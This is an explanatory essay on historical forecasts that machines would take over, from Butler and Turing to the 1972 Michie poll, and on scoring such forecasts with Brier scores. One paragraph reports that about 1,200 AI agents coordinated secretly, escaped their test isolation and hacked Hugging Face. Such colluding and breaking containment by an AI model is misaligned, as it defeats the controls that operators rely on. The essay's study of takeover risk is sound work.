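# Forecasts that machines would take over, and how they have fared

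## What counts as a forecast of machine takeover, and how is one scored?

A forecast of machine takeover is a prediction that machines will gain lasting control over human affairs without people's consent. Writers, engineers and scientists have made such predictions since 1863, and others have replied with equal assurance that it will never happen. No takeover has happened as of December 2026, but that doesn't make all of the forecasters wrong. Only some of them named a year, some meant unemployment rather than conquest, and very few said how sure they were. Anyone who wants to hold a failed forecast against its author, or against people who make similar forecasts now, first has to work out what the author claimed.

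### What a takeover is

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales uses "AI takeover" only for cases in which AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity by doing so. He excludes a group of people using AI to seize power for themselves, since people still rule, and a world that has grown too complex for anyone to steer. "Lasting control without consent" also requires machines to end up in charge, but it is a little wider than his definition because they could end up with control that nobody meant to give away.

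Job loss doesn't meet that test. Machines could do all the paid work in a country whose citizens still vote, own the machines and can switch them off. Dependence on computers comes closer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a future in which AI runs supply chains that no human could manage, and shutting it off, like shutting off the power grid, would cause immense harm. But people can depend on a system without being governed by it, as they already do with the grid. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a sensible threshold. It counts delegation as permanent disempowerment only once people have lost both their influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way of regaining it.

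Extinction is also distinct from takeover. It would certainly end human control, but people could cause it by using AI as a weapon, without any machine being in control. A takeover could also leave everyone alive. Sienicki and Sienicki allow that humans might be permanently disempowered yet survive and even prosper materially. So a survey question about extinction is not a question about takeover, although people often confuse the two.

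Bales distinguishes several kinds of "disempowerment". Domination is when machines exercise illegitimate power over people, incapacitation is when people can no longer get food and shelter or build decent lives, and disenfranchisement is when humanity loses influence over the shape of civilisation. Most of the writing on takeover is about disenfranchisement, which could happen even to people who are well fed and have pleasant lives. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful machines, and that the case for expecting such machines is speculative.

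AI systems can also escape their operators without taking over much. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work through cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) recounts the episode to illustrate how AI systems might bypass containment. The paper, whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, still treats loss of control over highly capable systems as a future risk. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) helps to explain why an escape differs from a takeover: humanity might keep control of the things it cares about even without direct control of AI systems.

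### Human-level machines and the intelligence explosion

Most takeover forecasts start from human-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that can do about everything an adult human mind can do, but researchers define this threshold very differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and people checked, gives two meanings for "high-level machine intelligence". It can mean a machine that outperforms humans at every task, or one that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, which is much easier. The review also reports a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which the median answer was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two things that a casual reader might take for the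 same event.

The machine doesn't exist yet under the strict wording. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6, an OpenAI model, fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Under a looser wording, two honest judges could disagree about whether it exists, because current systems are far better than people at some things and worse at others. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80 percent of domains may be very close to the goal or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 percent.

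An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine ability that follows once machines can design better machines. I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in the 1960s. Chan and colleagues define it as AI-driven progress that packs years of advances into months or less. In the version that worries them most, AI systems do the research that improves AI software, and the improved systems form a larger and faster research workforce that produces still better systems. This loop accelerates only if the growth of the workforce more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists measure this balance with a number *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1, progress slows. At exactly 1 it continues at the same pace, and above 1 it speeds up for as long as *r* stays there.

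Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If those values held after full automation, and nothing else limited progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Both are big assumptions, because the estimates rest on limited data and simplified models, and a shortage of computing power for experiments might stop the loop. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting near it.

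An explosion isn't a takeover, and neither requires the other. Machines could improve very fast and remain obedient, or gain control slowly over decades.

### The links of a takeover forecast

For a takeover to happen, people have to build human-level machines, the machines have to act against human control, and they have to succeed. A forecaster needs a reason to expect each of these. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence for one step in a pathway doesn't automatically support the rest.

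The most careful version of such a chain comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He gives it six premises and a deadline of 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what power over people would do for those plans.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
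3. Building ones that would never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some of the deployed systems do seek power, and cause something like $1 trillion of damage or more between them.
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

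The sixth premise is mostly a value judgement. The other five are about events, and each assumes that the ones before it came true, so the probabilities multiply. Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5 percent in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sorts his premises similarly, with separate claims for timelines, power-seeking and disempowerment.

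People who disagree about takeover often disagree about only one of these steps. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Leonard Dung holds that AI systems with misaligned goals will try to disempower humanity because doing so is useful for a large range of such goals. He also holds that if they are able to do it and try by 2100, they will succeed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the claim that they would try. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same means, including power. Thorstad argues that the case for takeover needs a strong version of this thesis and that its leading defenders haven't established one. His objection doesn't depend on when human-level machines arrive.

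This is why a missed date is little evidence about whether human-level machines would take over. Someone who expected such machines by 1990, and a takeover soon after, was wrong about 1990, but nobody has tested the takeover claim because the machines didn't exist. A forecaster could also name the right year for human-level machines and be wrong about the takeover. Even a correct date for building the machines in a laboratory may be a poor guide to their effects outside it. Sarma and colleagues note that American factories began to electrify two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, although they warn that software can spread much faster.

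According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control requires AI systems with sufficient capability and a propensity to use it harmfully. In February, the report described early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

### Kinds of forecast

Whether anyone can mark a forecast right or wrong depends mostly on its wording.

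| Kind of forecast | Typical wording | What would settle it | Can anyone score it in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated, date passed | "Machines will rule by 2020" | The end of 2020 | Yes |
| Dated, still open | "Machines will rule by 2070" | A takeover, or the end of 2070 | No |
| Undated | "Some day machines will rule" | Only a takeover | No |
| Conditional | "If people build human-level machines, the machines will take over" | Human-level machines, and then what they do | No |
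| Probabilistic, with a date | "There is a 5% chance of takeover by 2020" | The end of 2020 | Yes |
| Flat denial | "Machines will never rule" | Only a takeover | No |

An expired forecast is one whose last date has passed without the event. People who said "some day" or "never" have an advantage over those who named a year. Waiting cannot prove "some day" wrong or "never" right, so both groups can keep their reputations indefinitely. A denial with a date can be tested, as with "not before 2020", which came true.

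A conditional forecast can't be scored as right or wrong until its condition is met. Many famous takeover forecasts are conditional when read in full, which makes them more defensible than their reputation suggests, but also less informative. Vague conditions make scoring harder still, because people who can't agree on what a human-level machine is won't agree on when the condition has been met.

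People are still making new dated forecasts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The update's title places the intelligence explosion in 2027, so anyone will be able to check the forecast at the end of that year. If it fails, it shouldn't be counted as a failed forecast of takeover, because it is a forecast of an intelligence explosion.

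### Calibration and the Brier score

Suppose that in 2000 three people gave their views on whether machines would take over. Anna put the chance of a takeover by 2020 at 90 percent. Ben put it at 5 percent. Clara said that a takeover would happen some day.

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasting. It is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, or (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. No takeover came by 2020, so Anna scores (0.90 − 0)² = 0.81 and Ben scores (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025. Had machines taken over in 2019, Anna would have scored 0.01 and Ben 0.9025. Anna's 0.81 is much worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by answering 50 percent. Clara gets no score because she gave neither a probability nor a date.

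Ben's score on takeover is excellent, but a good takeover score can hide a poor forecast of AI progress. Suppose he reached 5 percent by giving a 50 percent chance to human-level machines by 2020, a 50 percent chance that such machines would act against human control, and a 20 percent chance that they would succeed if they did (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05). His forecast of the machines' arrival scores 0.25, the same as anyone gets by always answering 50 percent. His other two estimates can't be scored, because human-level machines didn't arrive by then.

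One good score also doesn't show that 5 percent was the right number. That is a question of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If Ben is well calibrated, about one in twenty of the events to which he gives 5 percent will happen, and nobody can check that from a single case. The Brier score does at least encourage honesty. If the true chance of an event is *q* and a forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't change *q*(1 − *q*), so he can improve his expected score only by moving *p* towards *q*.

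Brier scores differ little between low forecasts of an unlikely event. If the true chance was 5 percent, Ben could expect to score 0.0475 and a denier who said zero could expect 0.05. Telling the two apart with any confidence would take hundreds of independent questions of this sort, and there have been far fewer. Someone who gave 5 percent for 2000, 2010 and 2020 has three scores, but they come from more or less the same question. No takeover had happened by the deadline of any forecast that has come due so far, so a ranking by Brier score would put whoever gave the lowest probability on top. The score can show that Anna forecast badly, but not whether Ben or the denier had the better judgement.

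A forecast that names a date can be scored once the date passes, and enough forecasters named years now past to make a scorecard possible. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless list "no resolved forecasts" among the field's problems, because artificial general intelligence, their term for roughly human-level AI, is a one-time event that hasn't occurred. That is too strong for dated forecasts in general, but it holds for the ones that matter most today, nearly all of which are still open. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see his claims confirmed or falsified. If 2070 ends without a takeover, his original 5 percent will score 0.0025 and a forecast of 10 percent will score 0.01, and nobody will learn much from the difference.

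## Who first predicted that machines would take control?

The earliest well-known prediction that machines would rule over people is in a letter that Samuel Butler, a New Zealand sheep farmer who later became a novelist, sent to a Christchurch newspaper in 1863. Over the next century a playwright, several mathematicians and some of the founders of AI took up the theme, but they didn't all predict the same thing. Butler predicted machine rule, Norbert Wiener wrote warnings, and Herbert Simon's famous forecasts were about what machines would be able to do. None of them named a year for a takeover, and the nearest anyone came to a deadline was a thousand years.

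### Butler's letter and *Erewhon*

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, which he signed "Cellarius", Butler applied the theory of evolution to engines and clocks. He argued that machines had advanced from the lever to the Great Eastern, the largest steamship of the day, far faster than any animal had evolved, and that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals. People kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this power would become for machines what intellect had been for humans. He predicted that "in the course of ages" people would find themselves the inferior race.

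In Butler's version, machines would take control gradually and without war, as more and more people spent their lives tending them. People would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off than in their present wild state. The machines would treat people kindly because they needed people to build and repair them, at least until they could reproduce by themselves, which Butler thought a very remote prospect. He then called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, it only proved that the servitude had already begun. That argument is weak because it treats dependence as subjection.

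He gave no date, but he called the outcome "simply a question of time" and wrote that no truly philosophic mind could doubt it for a moment.

Butler rewrote and expanded the letter for a London paper in 1865 and again for his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which describes a country that has destroyed most of its machinery. The narrator translates *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do it. Its fictional author makes a better argument than any in the letter. He accepts that machines have little consciousness now, but points out that molluscs don't have much either, and that conscious animals arose on a planet that once had no consciousness at all. Machines have come this far in a thousand years and the world may last another twenty million, so he sees "no security" against their eventually becoming conscious. He fears the speed at which machines are changing,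 not any existing machine, and wants to stop their development while people still can.

In the novel's concluding chapter on *The Machines*, some Erewhonians who would be content to live under machine rule expect that the revolution will hardly come in ten thousand years, "or ten times that". The treatise presents their view only to reject it, so the figure shouldn't be reported as Butler's forecast. The same chapter has a rival theory, that machines are extra limbs. A spade lengthens a man's forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. If that is right, machines can't supplant people, because they are part of people.

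Butler told Charles Darwin in a letter of 11 May 1872 that the takeover theory was "obviously absurd" and that he had first developed it "for mere fun". He had put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. According to the letter's editors, his target was *The Analogy of Religion*, a 1736 book by the theologian Joseph Butler. Samuel Butler also hinted at this publicly in the *Preface to Second Edition*, where he mentioned the "specious misuse of analogy" without naming the book.

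There is some reason to discount this. He was writing to a man he revered and thought he might have offended, and he probably saw something in a joke he kept rewriting for nine years. But in the 1901 *Preface to the Revised Edition*, he stood by a different idea. He recalled a second newspaper article that had treated machines from another point of view, and said it had led him to a theory of life he believed "quite sound". He made no such claim for machine rule. Butler was among the first to set out the argument for a takeover, but he is a poor example of someone who believed it.

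Other Victorians had similar ideas. In the twenty years after 1860, at least three authors wrote at length about self-reproducing, evolving machines and what they might mean for humanity, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea.

### Čapek's robots and Turing's two talks

The violent version of the story comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920 and staged in Prague in 1921. The play introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. Its robots are artificial workers made of living tissue rather than metal. A factory sells them all over the world until they revolt and kill everyone except one man. Čapek was writing a drama rather than a forecast, but he portrayed the takeover as an uprising, which Butler had not done.

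Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, discussed the prospect of machines taking control in two BBC radio talks in 1951. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) described a machine that would learn from experience. It would keep a record of its past choices and their results, and a schoolmaster would train it with two keys that stood for pleasure and pain. Assuming for the sake of argument that such machines were possible, he thought they would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", because they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded that people should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage, as Samuel Butler had described in *Erewhon*.

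This forecast is conditional, and its "therefore" is not fully supported. Turing gave reasons to think that machines would become cleverer than people, but none to think that cleverer machines would seek control or that people would be unable to stop them. His mention of *Erewhon* suggests that he had in mind a gradual surrender rather than a revolt. The first forecast of takeover from a major computer scientist also draws on a book whose author had disowned the theory.

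Turing's remark about a thousand years comes from the other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast on 15 May 1951. He said that machines might come to think better than people and supersede them, and that if this danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium. He was bolder about what machines would be able to do. He thought it probable that by the end of the century, 49 years away, a machine could answer typed questions so well that people would find it extremely hard to tell it from a human being. He admitted that this probably needed a computer at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, and that nobody yet knew how to program it.

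The philosopher Diane Proudfoot argues in *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) that Turing was making fun of people's fears, at a time when newspapers were warning that computers might turn from the "controlled monster" into "the monster in control". Turing did joke that people might keep the machines in their place by turning off the power at strategic moments, but he added that the human species would still feel greatly humbled. He also joked that pigs or rats might supersede humanity. He said people had stopped worrying about that because they had lived with both animals for so long without either getting much cleverer, but that the danger from machines was much closer and "can give us anxiety".

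Proudfoot acknowledges that Turing's humour had a serious edge. She also places his remark about the millennium directly before his line about machines taking control, as if he had said them together, but they come from separate talks. The millennium was his deadline for the danger that machines would outthink and supersede people. He never said when, or whether, they would go on to govern people.

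### Wiener's warnings and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he warned mostly about jobs, predicting that demand for purely repetitive factory labour would end abruptly and permanently.

Wiener's article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, is about control. Its argument requires only that machines be faster than people, not more intelligent. A machine might finish a task long before anyone understood how it was doing it. People could in theory criticise what it was doing, but they might not know enough to do so until the damage had already happened.

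Wiener's second worry was about the instructions machines are given. Suppose that a country relies on a machine that has learned to win a war game, and the game's rules for victory don't match what the country wants. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* reproduces a passage in which he says such a machine would quite likely win on points at the cost of national survival. He compared it to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because the broom, like the war machine, goes on obeying.

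When U.S. News & World Report asked Norbert Wiener in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might someday get the upper hand, he said that there was "definitely" that danger if people didn't take a realistic attitude, and he blamed intellectual laziness. He was certain of the danger but not that machines would take control, and he gave no date. It would be odd to count this as a failed prediction, because people give warnings in the hope that the thing won't happen.

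Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher whose checkers program was one of the best-known learning machines of the time, published what he called a refutation in *Science* that September. Its central passage appears in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that people haven't put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who believed otherwise had to believe either in magic or that the human will was an illusion. He put no date or probability on this, writing that a machine "will not and cannot" do such things until someone has instructed it how to proceed.

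Samuel's argument is a good reply to *R.U.R.*, but a weaker one to Wiener. The war-game machine needs no will of its own, because it causes disaster by doing what people mistakenly told it to do. Samuel's wording allows for this, since a programmer who specifies a goal may not have worked out which subsidiary intentions will follow from it. Turing had already addressed the point in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, when he discussed Ada Lovelace's remark that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a Victorian design for a computer, could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. He agreed that a machine does only what people order, but said they needn't know what the consequences of their orders will be.

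Samuel didn't change his mind. Samuel (1981) praised Wiener's early paper *The Future of Automatic Machinery* as level-headed because Wiener had not yet seen great harm in computers. He also mentioned Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation", which he feared recent developments would have made much worse.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, gave both a mechanism for machines to pull far ahead of people and a year for it to happen, which the others had not done. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) begins with the fact that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. Good concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Once engineers could do that, they could probably build one with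 the intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a much larger and more economical one. Science would then advance explosively, far faster than it ever had. Medicine would leap ahead from one month to the next, and human scientists might be left with a minor part.

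The first step is doubtful, because it uses the time evolution took to measure how hard the engineering is. Machines were already developing in a different order from evolution. As Good himself noted, computers could play draughts and prove elementary theorems by 1962. His lizard can't play draughts, but nobody had built a machine anything like a lizard.

The last step has a larger gap. Good simply took it for granted that the machines' gains would outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. One of the book's editors noticed the problem and added a note to the essay, saying that some scientific questions might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. (The editor's example was psychical research.)

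Good considered other obstacles. A selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling, which would leave people with machines that were merely "fantastically useful" for retrieving information. He thought it "odds on" (more likely than not) that no such ceiling existed.

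He wrote that his guess for the year, for what it was worth, was 1978. He put the cost at about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion, and explained it by counting the brain's neurons and their connections. His only explanation for the year was that he expected work on AI to grow exponentially for the next eight years or so.

This was one of four dates Good gave in forecasts from 1959 to 1970. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) collected the forecasts in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The gaps in the table are calculated from those dates.

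| Written | What Good expected | Due | Years ahead | How sure he was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1979 (1972 to 1989) | 20 (13 to 30) | A guess that applied only if it happened by 2059, which was "odds on" |
| 1962 | A self-redesigning machine and the explosion | 1978 | 16 | A guess |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" | By the end of 2000 | Up to 35 | "More probable than not" |
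| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994 (1984 to 2004) | 24 (14 to 34) | Plus or minus 10 years |

Good's 1959 forecast is more cautious than it looks. He estimated 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years, but only if someone built the brain within a century. He thought that more likely than not, which leaves room for a sizeable chance that nobody would.

His 1965 forecast that it would probably happen by 2000 is compatible with a best guess of 1978, so it wasn't a retreat from that date. He did retreat in 1970, when he gave a date 16 years later than the one in his 1962 essay. Over those eight years, the date had receded twice as fast as time passed. The 1959 forecast is harder to compare because it was for a useful artificial brain. That is a lower bar than an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that can far surpass all the intellectual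 activities of any person, however clever.

In 1962 Good expected people to stay in charge, and none of these dates was for a takeover. Robots would take orders from humans, and the great machines would be oracles, offering sensible political and economic advice. Sooner or later there should be only one, under the control of the United Nations. But he also imagined that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would presumably decide to connect themselves into one, apparently without either government having a say. He welcomed this as a possible route to world government. If two machines merged on their own initiative and went on to run the world, that would be a takeover, however well it turned out. By 1965 he had added an explicit proviso. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how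 to keep it under control.

### Simon's forecasts of ability

Herbert Simon, an American economist and one of the founders of AI, made forecasts that were in some ways bolder than Good's, though they had nothing to do with machines taking control. In a 1957 talk that Muehlhauser quotes, he said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that in the "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no year for that, but he predicted that by 1967 a computer would be the world chess champion and another would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.

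Simon's best-known line comes from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually quote the sentence by itself, which makes it sound like a forecast that humans would have nothing left to do. Muehlhauser quotes the surrounding passage, in which Simon was working out what jobs people would have in 1980. Simon based his answer on comparative advantage, the economic principle that each worker should do the tasks where they give up the least by not doing something else.

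Suppose that in an hour a machine can write ten reports or clean two rooms, while a person can write one report or clean one room. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to clean a room it could write five reports, while the person could write only one. More therefore gets done if the person cleans and the machine writes. Simon expected people to keep jobs in rough and irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. He expected them to do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and somewhat more maintenance of the system that did it.

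Muehlhauser thinks this context makes it less clear that Simon was predicting human-level machines. That seems too generous, because people can keep a comparative advantage even over a machine that beats them at everything, as in the example. Simon's claim about what machines would be capable of by 1980 is therefore about as strong in context as out of it. The context does rule out any suggestion that people would be idle, let alone under the machines' control, so any error in the forecast was about what machines would be able to do.

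The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider was less optimistic. In the same year, he described a partnership in which people would set the goals and computers would do the routine work. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines wouldn't do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. That would leave about fifteen years to use the partnership, though he added that it might be ten or 500. Nobody seems to have polled AI researchers before 1972, so it's hard to tell whether Simon's view or Licklider's was more typical.

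Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders, was closer to Simon in his forecasts of what machines would be able to do. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Unlike Simon, he also raised the question of control. In a passage from September 1966 that Scientific American reprinted as *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, he predicted that a rapid evolutionary process would begin once programs could really improve themselves. He left open whether people could keep control of the resulting machines, and whether they would want to.

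## What did AI researchers believe about takeover around 1970?

AI researchers around 1970 disagreed about whether machines would take over. In a 1972 poll of computer scientists, about half of those who answered the question called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. People who write about the period often quote a more dramatic magazine article, in which Marvin Minsky predicts machines of average human intelligence in "three to eight years" and says they might keep people as pets. Minsky denied making the prediction.

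### The article in *Life*

On 20 November 1970, *Life* magazine published Brad Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California. Darrach described the robot searching room after room for a block on a platform, then pushing a ramp against the platform to roll up and knock the block off. He wrote that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself and reach genius level in a few months, and a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable".

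The forecast would have put human-level machines between 1973 and 1978. Darrach checked it with other researchers, many of whom thought it somewhat wishful. He wrote that "Give us 15 years" was a common remark, but that all of them agreed the machine would come.

The article also gives a fairly complete argument that machines would take over. People already depended on computers to run telephones, power grids and food distribution, and AI experts expected governments to hand over economic planning and military strategy too, because machines would be faster and cheaper. A programmer could tell such a machine to test its decisions for their value to human beings, but a machine that could write its own programs could also, without any malice, write one that overrode the test. Minsky reportedly said that unplugging a system that ran a country's economy or defence would be like cutting off the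 country's food supply, and would leave America at the mercy of the Russians, whom he put about three years behind. Once computers got control, people might never get it back, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets".

This combines Butler's idea of gradual dependence with Good's intelligence explosion, and is also an answer to Turing's joke about turning off the power at strategic moments. But Darrach reported that many computer scientists, most of them hardware engineers, dismissed talk of computer autonomy as "cybernetic hoopla".

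Much of the article may not be true. Muehlhauser collected the evidence against it, mainly from two histories of AI. In one, by Pamela McCorduck, Bert Raphael of the Shakey project says that his team never demonstrated anything for Darrach, because they were switching computer systems the whole time he was there. Raphael also says that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. McCorduck adds that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal. In the other history, Daniel Crevier writes that Minsky vehemently denied the three-to-eight-year statement when he saw it in print. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky still called the quotation "made up".

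Darrach also made errors. He misspelled Shakey's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed that the robot, with the right equipment and some basic instructions, could explore the moon for months without a signal from Earth. According to Crevier, it could barely negotiate a straight corridor. The ramp trick was real, though. The institute had photographs of Shakey doing it in October 1969, so Darrach could have described it without having seen it.

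Raphael and Minsky both had reason to disown an embarrassing article, and in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal, which would show exactly what Minsky denied. But if Crevier is right, Minsky objected within a year, so he wasn't covering up a failed forecast, and the prediction of three to eight years shouldn't be held against him. The quote "Give us 15 years" is no more reliable, since it comes from unnamed people in the same article.

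Minsky's own statements are optimistic enough to make the quotations in *Life* plausible. In 1967 he predicted that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation," which runs into the 1990s, well past 1978. At a panel discussion in 1961 he said it was still possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than an IBM 704. In a 1966 article, Minsky had already asked whether people could keep control of programs that began to improve themselves. So he may well have said something like the warnings in *Life*, but the 1966 article is a much better source for them.

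In the 1997 interview, Minsky remembered having been a realist. He said he had agreed with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that with hard work an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser couldn't find McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977, or Minsky endorsing it before 1981. But McCarthy gave almost the same range, five to five hundred years, in a letter of April 1972. The letter makes Minsky's recollection a little more believable, but the recollection still fits badly with his being "convinced" in 1967 that a generation would be enough.

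### The poll of 1972

Much better evidence comes from a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field". Donald Michie, who was running the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, reported the results in a *Nature* article, *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973). The poll is the earliest known survey of experts on when human-level machines would arrive, and it also covered "the risk of ultimate 'takeover' of human affairs by intelligent machines".

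Michie graphed the dates but described the answers on takeover only in words. The percentages below are Muehlhauser's reading of a table that other researchers published later in 1973. They add up to 101 because of rounding.

| Question | Answer | Share | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will a computer show intelligence at adult human level? | Within 20 years | 27% | Wrong since 1992 |
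| | In 20 to 50 years | 32% | Wrong since 2022 |
| | In more than 50 years | 42% | Right so far |
| How great is the risk of takeover in the end? | Negligible | About half of those replying | Can't be scored |
| | Substantial | Most of the rest | Can't be scored |
| | Overwhelming | A few | Can't be scored |

The people who said "within 20 years" were wrong. The middle group is harder to judge, because the questionnaire offered only a few dates. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts what appear to be five options, and suggests that someone who expected 35 years might have rounded up to 50. Others may have chosen 50 and meant "about 50". If we generously say that today's systems have reached adult human level, those people were only a few years early, a small error for a forecast made in 1972. Even on that view, the last group was right that it would take more than 50 years, though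 some of them may have thought it would never happen.

Grace wrote in January 2015 that almost three quarters of the predictions had not yet been proved wrong. That share fell to 42 percent when the 50-year deadline passed at the end of 2022.

Nobody asked the respondents how confident they were, but one can calculate a rough Brier score by treating the share who expected human-level machines by a given year as the group's probability. The group's forecast for 1992, 20 years ahead, was a sensible 27 percent, which scores 0.07. Its forecast for 2022, 50 years ahead, was 59 percent, which was too optimistic and scores about 0.35, worse than the 0.25 that a flat 50 percent would have scored.

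Their answers on takeover will probably never be scored, because the question had no deadline, "substantial" could mean 5 percent or 50, and Michie's summary leaves it unclear whether the risk was conditional on someone building the machines. Someone who expected human-level machines in the 22nd century could consistently have called the risk negligible in the near term or substantial in the long run.

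If the same people answered both questions, at least some of the concern about takeover in 1972 didn't depend on the belief that human-level machines were near. About half of the respondents thought the risk was more than negligible, but only 27 percent expected human-level machines within 20 years. Even if everyone in that 27 percent was worried about takeover, another 23 percent or so were worried about machines they thought were more than 20 years away. Still, most respondents thought that success in machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy.

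The poll's reliability is harder to judge. Michie offered it only as a sample of "subjective opinion", because he thought such forecasts lacked an objective basis. He didn't explain how he chose the 67, how many people declined to take part, or how many skipped the takeover question. Grace puts the number of respondents at 63, perhaps because the other four gave no date. *Michie Survey*, a page by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, calls it unclear whether Michie ran the poll. The historian Powell has since largely settled that point in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (2023), after finding the questionnaire in the Rockefeller Foundation's archives and identifying it as one that Michie had also handed out at a small conference in Italy in June 1972.

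### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

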